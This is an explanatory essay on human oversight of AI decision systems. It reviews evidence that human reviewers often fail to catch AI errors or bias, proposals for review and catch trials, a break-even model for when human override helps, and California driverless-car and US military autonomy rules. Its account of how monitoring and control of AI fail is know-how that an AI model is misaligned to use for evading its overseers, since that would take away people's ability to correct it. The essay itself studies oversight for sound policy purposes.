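People generally did better with AI than without it, but the combination tended to do worse than the better of the two alone. For example, if a person is right 70 percent of the time and an AI 85 percent, the two together might be right 80 percent of the time. The average loss of 0.23 has a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gain for creating content could easily be due to chance because few of the experiments covered such tasks.

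This complicates the case for laws that require human oversight. Adding a person improved results most where people were already better than the AI at the task, perhaps because they could also tell when to trust the AI. But organisations have the most reason to adopt a system when it outperforms their staff, and in those cases adding a person tended to make the results worse. Showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence did not clearly help.

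However, the experiments are an imperfect test of oversight. Most gave people advice and let them make the final decision, so they provide little evidence about supervisors who watch a running system. Average scores also give little weight to the rare, severe errors that oversight is mainly supposed to prevent. An experiment in which the AI performs steadily cannot show how much a person helps when the inputs change and the AI starts failing.

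Two experiments from 2025 tested whether people would correct an unfair system. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a discriminatory AI or one programmed to be fair. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI showed less gender bias, although the participants' own biases still affected them. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and they lacked guidance on when to override the AI.

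In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose between job candidates for 16 occupations. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations to control how strongly it favoured one racial group. Participants chose candidates from every group at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the AI favoured a group, participants favoured it too, up to 90 percent of the time. Some followed biased recommendations that they rated as poor or unimportant.

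Carelessness may not be the whole explanation, because even a careful overseer who sees one case at a time may have no way to detect unfairness. The candidates in the second experiment had résumés of similar quality, so no single recommendation was obviously wrong. Suppose a system prefers the white candidate in 75 percent of such pairs. Someone who reviews five pairs will typically see it choose the white candidate three or four times, but a fair system would choose at least four white candidates nearly one time in five by chance. Over 100 pairs, 75 white candidates would be five standard errors above the 50 expected from a fair system. Chance could hardly explain that difference, and an analyst with the full record could find it quickly.

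People did better in a child-protection office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which hotline calls need an investigation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a period when a technical fault miscalculated some scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they had specific evidence independent of the score, which the Dutch officials reviewing unexplained scores generally lacked. A person with independent information can evidently correct some errors in real work, though the study does not show how often staff also overrode correct scores.

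### Green's case for review before use

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and government, argued in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) that if overseers often fail, a law that relies on them may do harm as well as waste their time. He examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some stressed that officials could depart from the algorithm's advice, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful".

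Green draws on experiments to show that people cannot reliably provide the oversight that the policies require, because they follow bad advice, override good advice and struggle to tell which is which. He also argues that the policies make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. An agency that might otherwise have to defend a doubtful algorithm can promise that an official will check every case. When the algorithm does harm, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the official. This makes Elish's moral crumple zone a predictable result of the policy as well as of the technology.

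Green would replace this with *institutional oversight*. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify giving it any role in the decision. If the agency planned to rely on human oversight, it would also have to provide evidence that people could do this in practice. It could go ahead only after the public or its representatives had reviewed the justification and approved.

Institutional review moves the burden of oversight from a clerk to a committee. Amsterdam came fairly close to this with Smart Check, which it tested for bias, discussed with benefit recipients and dropped after the pilot. But a committee can also approve a proposal without scrutiny, especially if officials hide the main problem. In the case of Robodebt, the proposal the Australian Cabinet approved did not mention income averaging.

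European law already requires some checks on high-risk systems, but it does not require public approval or evidence that the chosen overseers catch errors. Companies must assess a high-risk system before selling it, although most may do this themselves. Public bodies must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights and may use it only if it is in an EU database.

The evidence for Green's first step, that people oversee algorithms poorly, is strong for the designs that researchers have tested, but the Allegheny study shows that people sometimes do better. His second step, about legitimacy, does not depend on how often they fail, because an agency can use a signature to deflect blame whether the signatory catches 10 percent of errors or 60 percent. Requiring agencies to publish that percentage would weaken the excuse while keeping a person in the process.

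### Zerilli's case for withholding most tools

The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues drew a different conclusion from similar evidence in 2019. They focused on what they called the *control problem*, the tendency of people who supervise a mostly reliable system to become complacent. The problem affects both experts and novices, and training does little to reduce it.

Some researchers have argued that the danger is greatest when a system works well enough to earn trust but still fails often enough to do harm, as with cars that need a supervising driver. The danger is lower with a visibly poor system, because people stay alert, and with a nearly perfect one, because there are few errors to miss.

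Zerilli and colleagues therefore argued that organisations should generally not use decision tools for high-stakes or safety-critical decisions unless the tools are significantly better than people at the task. If a tool falls short, they would split the task into smaller parts, automate only those that software does almost perfectly, and have people do the rest instead of monitoring the software. They allowed exceptions for obviously imperfect tools that add information a person lacks, such as a statistical estimate of whether a prisoner will reoffend. But they warned that users could become complacent as such a tool improved.

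Their example of a good division of labour was New Zealand's accident compensation scheme, which receives about 2 million claims a year and accepts about 96 percent of them. In 2018 the agency was preparing a system, trained on 12 million past claims, that would accept simple claims automatically and send the rest to staff. The system could not reject claims, so a mistake might cost the scheme money or delay a claim, but would not by itself deny an injured person treatment.

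Letting software approve applications but not reject them protects people only if those it doesn't approve are treated fairly afterwards and are no worse off than before. The Dutch childcare model only cleared applications or passed them to officials, but the families whose applications it passed on lost their payments.

A stronger objection comes from the meta-analysis, which found that people with AI did considerably better on average than people alone, even with tools that were far from perfect. If a person is right in 70 percent of cases alone and 78 percent with a mediocre tool, banning the tool means 8 fewer correct decisions in every 100. Zerilli and colleagues could reply that most experiments last an hour or so, while complacency may take months to develop, and that an average gain counts for little if the remaining errors are catastrophic. These are good reasons for caution with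 aircraft and reactors, but weaker ones for decisions that people can review and reverse, where an organisation can try the tool and measure the results.

Their standard also leaves open how to show that a system is better than people. A system can be better on average but much worse for one group, as with the imaginary train that fails to detect wheelchair users. Even if a system is far better, European law may still require human involvement. Zerilli and colleagues thought it would hardly matter if people simply followed such a system. That may be right about accuracy, but a person refused a loan may also want someone who can listen to an objection and answer it.

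### Conditions for effective oversight

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept much of this criticism. They write that oversight "can fail easily", can introduce new errors and may create an illusion of control, but they treat these as problems that better design can often reduce. Their framework covers whether the overseer has the right information, notices the relevant signs and interprets them correctly, and then whether the overseer can act and has an effective action available.

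Because an overseer has to get through all of these stages to correct an error, moderate weaknesses compound. Suppose 80 percent of a system's errors leave a visible sign, the overseer notices 70 percent of those signs and interprets 90 percent of the noticed ones correctly, and 90 percent of the resulting interventions work. The overseer would correct 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 45 percent of the errors. Perfect training in how to interpret the signs would raise the figure only to 50 percent. In this example, it would help more to have more errors leave visible signs and to make those signs easier to notice.

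The AI Act addresses most of these conditions in some form but leaves a good deal to the people who apply it.

| Condition | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable errors | A design that lets overseers detect anomalies and interpret the output | What share of errors they should catch |
| Competent overseers | Competence and training | How an organisation should test competence |
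| Real authority | Authority, and the ability to override or reverse an output | Whether overseers suffer for using it, for instance by missing a productivity target |
| Enough time | "Necessary support" | How many cases one person may review in a day |
| Workable interventions | A way to stop the system in a safe state | What to do when stopping is itself harmful |

The Act also requires systems to be supplied in a way that lets overseers "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is probably not enough, since earlier experiments found that briefing people about the bias did little to reduce it. Accountability worked better in an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, in which participants who had to justify their accuracy or overall performance showed less automation bias than others.

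An oversight job can look reasonable on paper but allow too little time. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's marking of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or under 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline marks and the kinds of answer the AI tended to mark too generously, but they needed to know the AI's weaknesses in advance to do this.

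Overseers also need a reason to keep trying. Sterz and colleagues argued in 2024 that an effective overseer needs "fitting intentions" and self-control as well as knowledge and the power to act. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), Faas, Dargasz and colleagues followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their comments had any effect, as the lecturer used them to update the assistant only once. A tool for filtering conversations made the work more interesting, but the tutors still could not tell whether it had any effect. The study shows how overseers can lose motivation, but it had only eight tutors and did not measure how many errors they caught, so it cannot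 show how much protection is lost as a result.

Some conditions are impossible for one person to meet, so Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct a single report, a developer might look for falling accuracy across thousands of scans, and a compliance officer might order the developer to retrain the system. Detecting the biased hiring recommendations described above is a task for someone who sees thousands of cases, because the pattern can't be seen in only five cases.

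Adding a second overseer may not increase scrutiny, because each might leave the responsibility to the other. Gaube and colleagues identified this risk when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two overseers, and psychologists have seen the same effect when two people monitor one machine. The AI Act's rule on biometric matches partly guards against it by requiring each person to verify the match separately. The safeguard would be stronger if neither knew the other's answer.

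Organisations could also measure oversight directly by inserting deliberate errors, known as *catch trials*, as Zerilli and colleagues recommended. If a reviewer misses all of 20 such errors, the organisation can be 95 percent confident that the reviewer catches fewer than about 14 percent of errors of that kind. The share of outputs that people override is a poor guide. If a system is wrong in 2 cases out of 100, a perfect reviewer will agree with it 98 times and one who approves everything will agree 100 times. A reviewer who overrides two correct outputs but misses both errors will have the same override rate as the perfect reviewer.

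Catch trials may also keep people alert, because errors no longer seem so rare. But the planted errors have to resemble real ones, and nobody can plant a kind of failure they haven't thought of. Someone also has to remove the planted errors before they take effect, which is simple in a benefits office that holds its letters until the evening but close to impossible in a car on a public road.

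## How long human override should last

Catch trials can also help an organisation decide whether to keep a human reviewer at all. Let e be the share of decisions that a system gets wrong, c the share of those errors that a reviewer corrects, and w the share of the system's correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly reverses. The reviewer leaves e(1−c) of the errors in place and adds (1−e)w new ones, so the final error rate is

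e(1−c) + (1−e)w.

Review reduces errors only if ec is greater than (1−e)w. The table shows how the effect of review changes as systems improve, for a reviewer who corrects half of a system's errors and wrongly reverses 1 percent of its correct decisions.

| System's error rate | Error rate after review | Effect per 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.9% | 410 fewer errors |
| 5% | 3.45% | 155 fewer errors |
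| 2% | 1.98% | 2 fewer errors |
| 1% | 1.49% | 49 more errors |
| 0.1% | 1.05% | 95 more errors |

Human review breaks even when the system's error rate, e, equals w ÷ (c + w), where c is the share of the system's errors that the reviewer corrects and w is the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer spoils. Here that is about 1.96 percent. As the system improves, a reviewer can go from useful to harmful without getting any worse at the job, because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct decisions to spoil.

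An organisation can check whether human review reduces errors without knowing any of the three rates. For yes-or-no decisions, it does if more than half of the reviewer's reversals are right, so the organisation only needs to follow up a sample of reversals. That is easy for a blocked card payment but hard for a refused loan, because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, ask when a person and an AI together do better than either alone. If any answer they agree on becomes the final decision, the pair does better than the AI alone when the person corrects the AI's errors more often than they reject its right answers. For the pair to do better than the person alone as well, the AI has to lead the person to abandon more wrong answers than right ones.

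People can seldom correct errors they would have made themselves, which limits c. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), an AI answered 68.9 percent of test items correctly. The AI was wrong and people were right on 8.9 percent of all items, so people relying on their own answers could have corrected at most 29 percent of its errors (8.9 ÷ 31.1). Combining the two sets of answers raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

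*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found more room for improvement. On 12.7 percent of all items, groups of three people were right and Anthropic's Sonnet model was wrong, so people could have corrected about 37 percent of its errors (12.7 ÷ 34.7). The mistakes of Sonnet and Google's Gemini also overlapped more with each other than with people's, which is a reason to prefer a human reviewer to a second AI. But here too, methods for choosing between the human and AI answers achieved little of the possible gain.

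### Harm, selection and skill

The simple model treats all errors as equally bad. If an error the reviewer corrects would have done k times as much harm as an error the reviewer introduces, review is worthwhile when eck is greater than (1−e)w. For the reviewer in the table, k must be more than about 2 if the system has a 1 percent error rate, and more than about 20 if the rate is 0.1 percent. Renewing a dangerous prescription could easily be 20 times as bad as sending a safe one to a doctor for a second look, so reviewing prescriptions may be worthwhile long after it stops reducing the number of errors.

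The model also assumes that the reviewer sees every case. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions, and 60 of them are among the 1,000 cases where it is least confident. If the reviewer checks only those 1,000, they correct 30 errors and introduce about 9, and the total falls to 79. Checking all 10,000 would raise it to 149. If the 1,000 cases are no more error-prone than the rest, they contain only 10 errors, and the reviewer corrects 5 but introduces about 10.

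Selective review therefore depends on whether a system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested this with AIs that were each right 66 percent of the time but differed in how well their confidence tracked their errors. When an AI's confidence tracked its errors better, people using it were more likely to beat both their own unaided score and the AI's. But in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence could not show which cases people should decide.

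Reviewers also change. With a system that errs 5 percent of the time, the reviewer in the table must correct at least 19 percent of the errors for review to do more good than harm, so they could lose considerable skill and still help. With a system that errs 2 percent of the time, they must correct 49 percent, and almost any decline makes review harmful. Estimates of how much skill doctors lose differ across the colonoscopy studies, but reviewers can get worse without losing any skill if they stop questioning a system that is nearly always right. Campagner and colleagues found signs of this, which they call the "dominance trap," in seven clinical case studies. Clinicians could become less likely to correct an AI when it was much more accurate than they were.

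Feedback can keep the same reviewers useful for longer. If they learn which of their reversals were wrong and cut w from 1 percent to 0.2 percent, the break-even error rate falls from about 2 percent to 0.4 percent.

A sudden distribution shift can make a reviewer valuable again. Suppose a system errs 1 percent of the time on normal days and 20 percent of the time on bad days, when conditions have changed. The reviewer in the table adds 0.49 percentage points to the error rate on a normal day and removes 9.2 on a bad one. Reviewing every decision every day then lowers the overall error rate only if more than about one day in 20 is bad. Reviewing only on bad days would be better, but somebody has to notice when one begins, and the reviewers have to be available and in practice.

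### Four views of when override should end

People can accept this arithmetic and still disagree about what to do, partly because some think more than accuracy is at stake.

Some would keep human control over certain decisions permanently. US Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep people in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The argument from responsibility is that someone must be able to answer for a death or a prison sentence, and nobody can put software on trial. The argument from dignity is that a person who could be killed or imprisoned deserves to have another person consider their case, even if a program would judge it more accurately.

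Neither argument depends on the reviewer reducing errors. With a system that errs 1 percent of the time, the reviewer in the table causes 49 extra errors in 10,000 decisions, and supporters of permanent control have to accept extra errors on roughly that scale. They also need the reviewer to make a real decision. If the reviewer signs whatever the software proposes, there is someone to blame, as in Elish's moral crumple zone, but no one has considered the affected person's case.

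Others would withdraw override once there is good evidence that the system is safe without it. Past the break-even point, each further review does more harm than good on average, and an injury is just as bad whether a reviewer or a program causes it. California's permits for driverless cars come close to this approach, as does Utah's prescription scheme, in which doctors review prescriptions for the first 250 patients.

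A decision to remove human reviewers should rest on a comparison of the system's error rate with and without a reviewer, which companies rarely publish. Evidence that the system beats people working alone is not enough. If people alone err 10 percent of the time and the system alone errs 5 percent of the time, adding the reviewer from the table still lowers the system's error rate to 3.45 percent.

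A third group would take people off individual decisions and have them audit the results, with the power to shut the system down. Green's institutional review applies similar thinking before a system goes into use. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a week, normally with a 1 percent error rate, and auditors carefully check a random 400 of them, expecting to find 4 errors. If they raise the alarm at 10, they will have a false alarm about once every two or three years. If the error rate jumps to 5 percent, they will have a more than 99 percent chance of noticing in the first week. But by then the system will have made about 400 more errors than usual, and the auditors will have seen only a few of them. Auditing is therefore much better suited to decisions that people can reverse, such as suspending a benefit, than to irreversible ones.

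The business ethicist Michael Santoro would go further and limit human override where it does more harm than good. He argues in *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don’t?* that late intervention is often too slow, inconsistent, and prone to the biases the system was meant to correct. If software sends too many police patrols to minority neighbourhoods, he would correct its data and its measure of risk instead of having officers second-guess each dispatch. He still wants managers to monitor the results. The case for limiting human control, at least for a few seconds, is even clearer when software takes over from an unconscious F-16 pilot.

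Santoro answers the objection that people notice things software misses. In his example, officers looking for an attacker's white van rely on unusual driving, the location and the time of day. If those cues are systematic enough to guide people, he argues, engineers can build them into the model. This is persuasive for cues that recur, but much less so for what the psychologist Paul Meehl called "broken leg" cases. A formula may correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every Friday, but anyone who knows he broke his leg this morning can make a better prediction. Nobody can list all such facts in advance, and trained systems are least reliable on unfamiliar inputs. A reasonable compromise is to let people override a system when they can name a specific fact it doesn't have, and to check afterwards whether those overrides were right.

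### California's permits for driverless cars

California removes the driver in stages and can put one back. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted its current rules on April 28, 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) and the rules themselves, California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, set out the following scheme for ordinary cars:

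| Stage | Who can intervene | What the company needs to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A test driver in the car | Complete 50,000 miles |
| Testing without a driver | Remote staff | Complete another 50,000 miles and submit a safety case |
| Deployment | Remote staff and emergency services | Keep to the permit, which has no expiry date |
| Restriction | Possibly a test driver again | Show that it has dealt with the fault |
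| Suspension or revocation | The affected cars may not drive themselves | Show that it has dealt with the fault |

For heavy lorries, the minimum is 500,000 miles at each testing stage. At least 200,000 of a lorry's million test miles must be in California, according to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog. The *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that the car is safe. It must cover mechanical and electronic faults, the limits of the AI, cybersecurity and the company's operations. The DMV may ask outside experts to review it.

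The required test miles are too few to show that a car is safer than a human driver. By the rule of three, 100,000 miles without an injury crash rule out only rates above 30 per million miles. If human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles, as in the earlier example, a company would need about 750,000 miles without one to show that its cars match them. The required test miles can reveal a car that often fails to detect cyclists, but evidence about rare dangers has to come from the safety case and from what happens after deployment. At its February 2026 pace, Waymo's fleet covered 750,000 miles in less than a day and a half.

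A company has to satisfy the DMV that its car poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury, but it does not have to prove that the car is better than a human driver. This leaves officials a good deal of discretion, and two of them could reasonably disagree about a car that crashes less than people do but in ways that people would not.

A permit covers only the conditions the company obtained it for. If the company wants to drive on a new type of road, enter a new area or raise the top speed by more than 15 mph, it must apply again, with an updated safety case and, for an ordinary car, at least 25,000 test miles. The rules list seven such changes, but an update that only alters how the software drives is not among them. This is a considerable gap, since an ordinary software update caused the fault that sent Waymo's cars past school buses.

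If a car turns out to be less safe than expected, the DMV can reduce the fleet, exclude certain roads or weather, limit the hours or require a test driver. It can impose these restrictions immediately if there is an imminent hazard, as it did when it took Waymo off the state's freeways. To return, Waymo must show that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV can also suspend a permit immediately for reasons that include an imminent hazard, false safety information and an open federal recall of the driving software.

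Some human control remains even when everything goes well. Since July 2026, companies with driverless cars have had to certify that emergency services can reach their remote staff within 30 seconds. An emergency official can declare an area closed, and the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. The new rules do not change the California Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements for robotaxi companies, according to the law firm Covington (2026).

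Under California's scheme, companies can earn permission to operate without human override on particular roads and in particular conditions, and they can lose that permission. The scheme would be harder to copy in welfare or medicine. A car crash is usually obvious within seconds, but it may take years to discover that a program wrongly accused someone of fraud, and an authority that cannot see the errors doesn't know when to bring back human reviewers.

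### Human judgement over military force

People most often propose permanent human control for decisions to kill, because these are irreversible and raise the question of responsibility most sharply. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues for human judgement by describing a long firefight that his US Army Ranger platoon fought in Afghanistan in 2009. He acknowledges in the title that soldiers also make terrible mistakes, so the case cannot rest on their reliability alone.

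US policy is less strict than people often assume. The main policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012. Its 2023 version requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might do this by deciding where and for how long a weapon may choose its own targets, without approving each strike. The directive also excludes some systems, including cyberweapons, mines and unarmed drones.

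Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for leaving the wording ambiguous. The vagueness has a practical reason, since a ship's crew under missile attack may have only seconds to respond, while an officer planning an air strike may have days. But the word "appropriate" gives neither of them much guidance about how much time or information a person needs.

The definition of a weapon system is another problem. The directive sorts weapons mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system too. This would make a large difference to override, because if software picks 50 targets from thousands of images and an officer approves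 the list, the officer has approved every strike but may know very little about any of them.

In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, so its details may change. While the update was pending, Just Security, a law and policy journal, warned that the term "autonomous weapons" still had no settled meaning.

Congress may turn part of the policy into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and systems that let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Bill text from the U.S. Senate (2026) would also make it policy to use autonomy and AI as much as practicable, with "continuous and rigorous human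 oversight". The two aims can conflict, because each added autonomous weapon gives the same overseers more to watch.

After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". "SI" is the administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence". In the same interview, he also said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

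If a general orders an attack and a thousand drones then choose their own targets, the attack satisfies the narrower promise but probably breaks the broader one. Bessent's remarks don't make clear which promise the presidents meant, and Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. Even a precise promise would be hard to verify, since a drone that waits for a person's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't. Meanwhile, Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon is setting deadlines for the new command.

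The error model gives some support to a permanent human veto, which lets people cancel strikes but not add them. Suppose software proposes 1,000 strikes, 50 of them on the wrong people, and a cautious officer cancels 25 of the wrong strikes but also 95 of the 950 right ones. If all mistakes count equally, the veto makes things worse, raising the total from 50 to 120. But the veto is worth keeping if hitting the wrong people is more than 3.8 times (95 ÷ 25) as bad as letting a real target go. Many people would put the ratio well above that, though it could be lower if the target is a missile about to hit a city.

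This argument still weakens as the software improves. If only 1 strike in 1,000 were wrong, the same officer would on average prevent about half a wrong strike and cancel 100 right ones per 1,000, so a wrong strike would have to be about 200 times as bad as a cancelled right one to justify the veto. Anyone who would keep the veto even then is probably relying on responsibility or dignity, which require different kinds of human control. A commander can accept responsibility for everything a weapon does in a certain area for an hour, as commanders already do for artillery. But this doesn't protect the dignity of a person whom the weapon selects in the fiftieth minute, because no one considered whether to kill that person. Protecting dignity would require a human decision about each target, which would rule out many uses that the present policy seems to allow.

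### Running for 72 hours without AI

Switching off a faulty system helps only if people can do without it. One proposed test is whether an institution could run for 72 hours without its AI, under stress, starting this week. Many organisations have never tried out their plans to "switch to manual". An override is also of little use if people are too afraid of the consequences to use it.

The proposal uses chemical plants as its example. AI in these plants mostly recommends settings and sorts alarms, although in a field test by the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR it controlled part of a plant for 35 days. Separate safety equipment shuts the plant down if the pressure or temperature gets too high, with or without AI. The question is whether the operators could keep the plant stable for the next three days. In an imagined exercise, the operators expect to regain control within half an hour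 but take much longer, and one of the younger operators realises that they have never run the equipment without the AI and have only seen it done in training slides.

To pass, a plant would need to decide in advance when to switch to manual control, such as when sensors fail or the AI's advice contradicts the instruments. An operator on shift would need permission to switch the AI off without first asking a distant technical team. The plant would also set a target, such as stable manual control within 30 minutes, and test whether its staff can meet it. Afterwards, staff would turn the AI back on to give advice, which they would compare with their own decisions while they continued to run the plant.

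The same test would look different in a benefits office. Suppose 2,000 claims arrive each day and the staff can decide 500 by hand. In 72 hours they would decide 1,500 of 6,000 claims and leave 4,500 waiting. If the system can process 2,500 claims a day when it comes back, the office would need another nine days to clear the backlog. That may be tolerable if one claim in ten is urgent, because the staff have time for all 600 urgent ones. But if the AI normally does the sorting, the staff would need another way to find those 600 among the 6,000.

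A service passes the test if it can still safely make the decisions that cannot wait, even at a slower pace than usual. A robotaxi company could park its whole fleet for three days with little harm in a city with plenty of buses and human drivers, but it might fail the test in ten years if most of those drivers have gone. Hospitals have to keep treating patients, so their doctors need to be able to find sepsis or read a scan unaided.

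Practice can also do harm. If the benefits office's staff make errors in 3 percent of claims and the AI in 1 percent, a three-day drill on real claims would cause about 30 extra errors among the 1,500 claims the staff decide, and delay the other 4,500. The office could avoid both harms by drilling on old claims with known answers, or by having one team at a time work without AI. Neither is as demanding as a real outage, when the queue grows and every team needs help at once. For an office that can undo its mistakes, an occasional full drill may be worth 30 errors. A hospital would probably do better to do most of its practice in simulation, and have its doctors read some real scans before they see the AI's answer.
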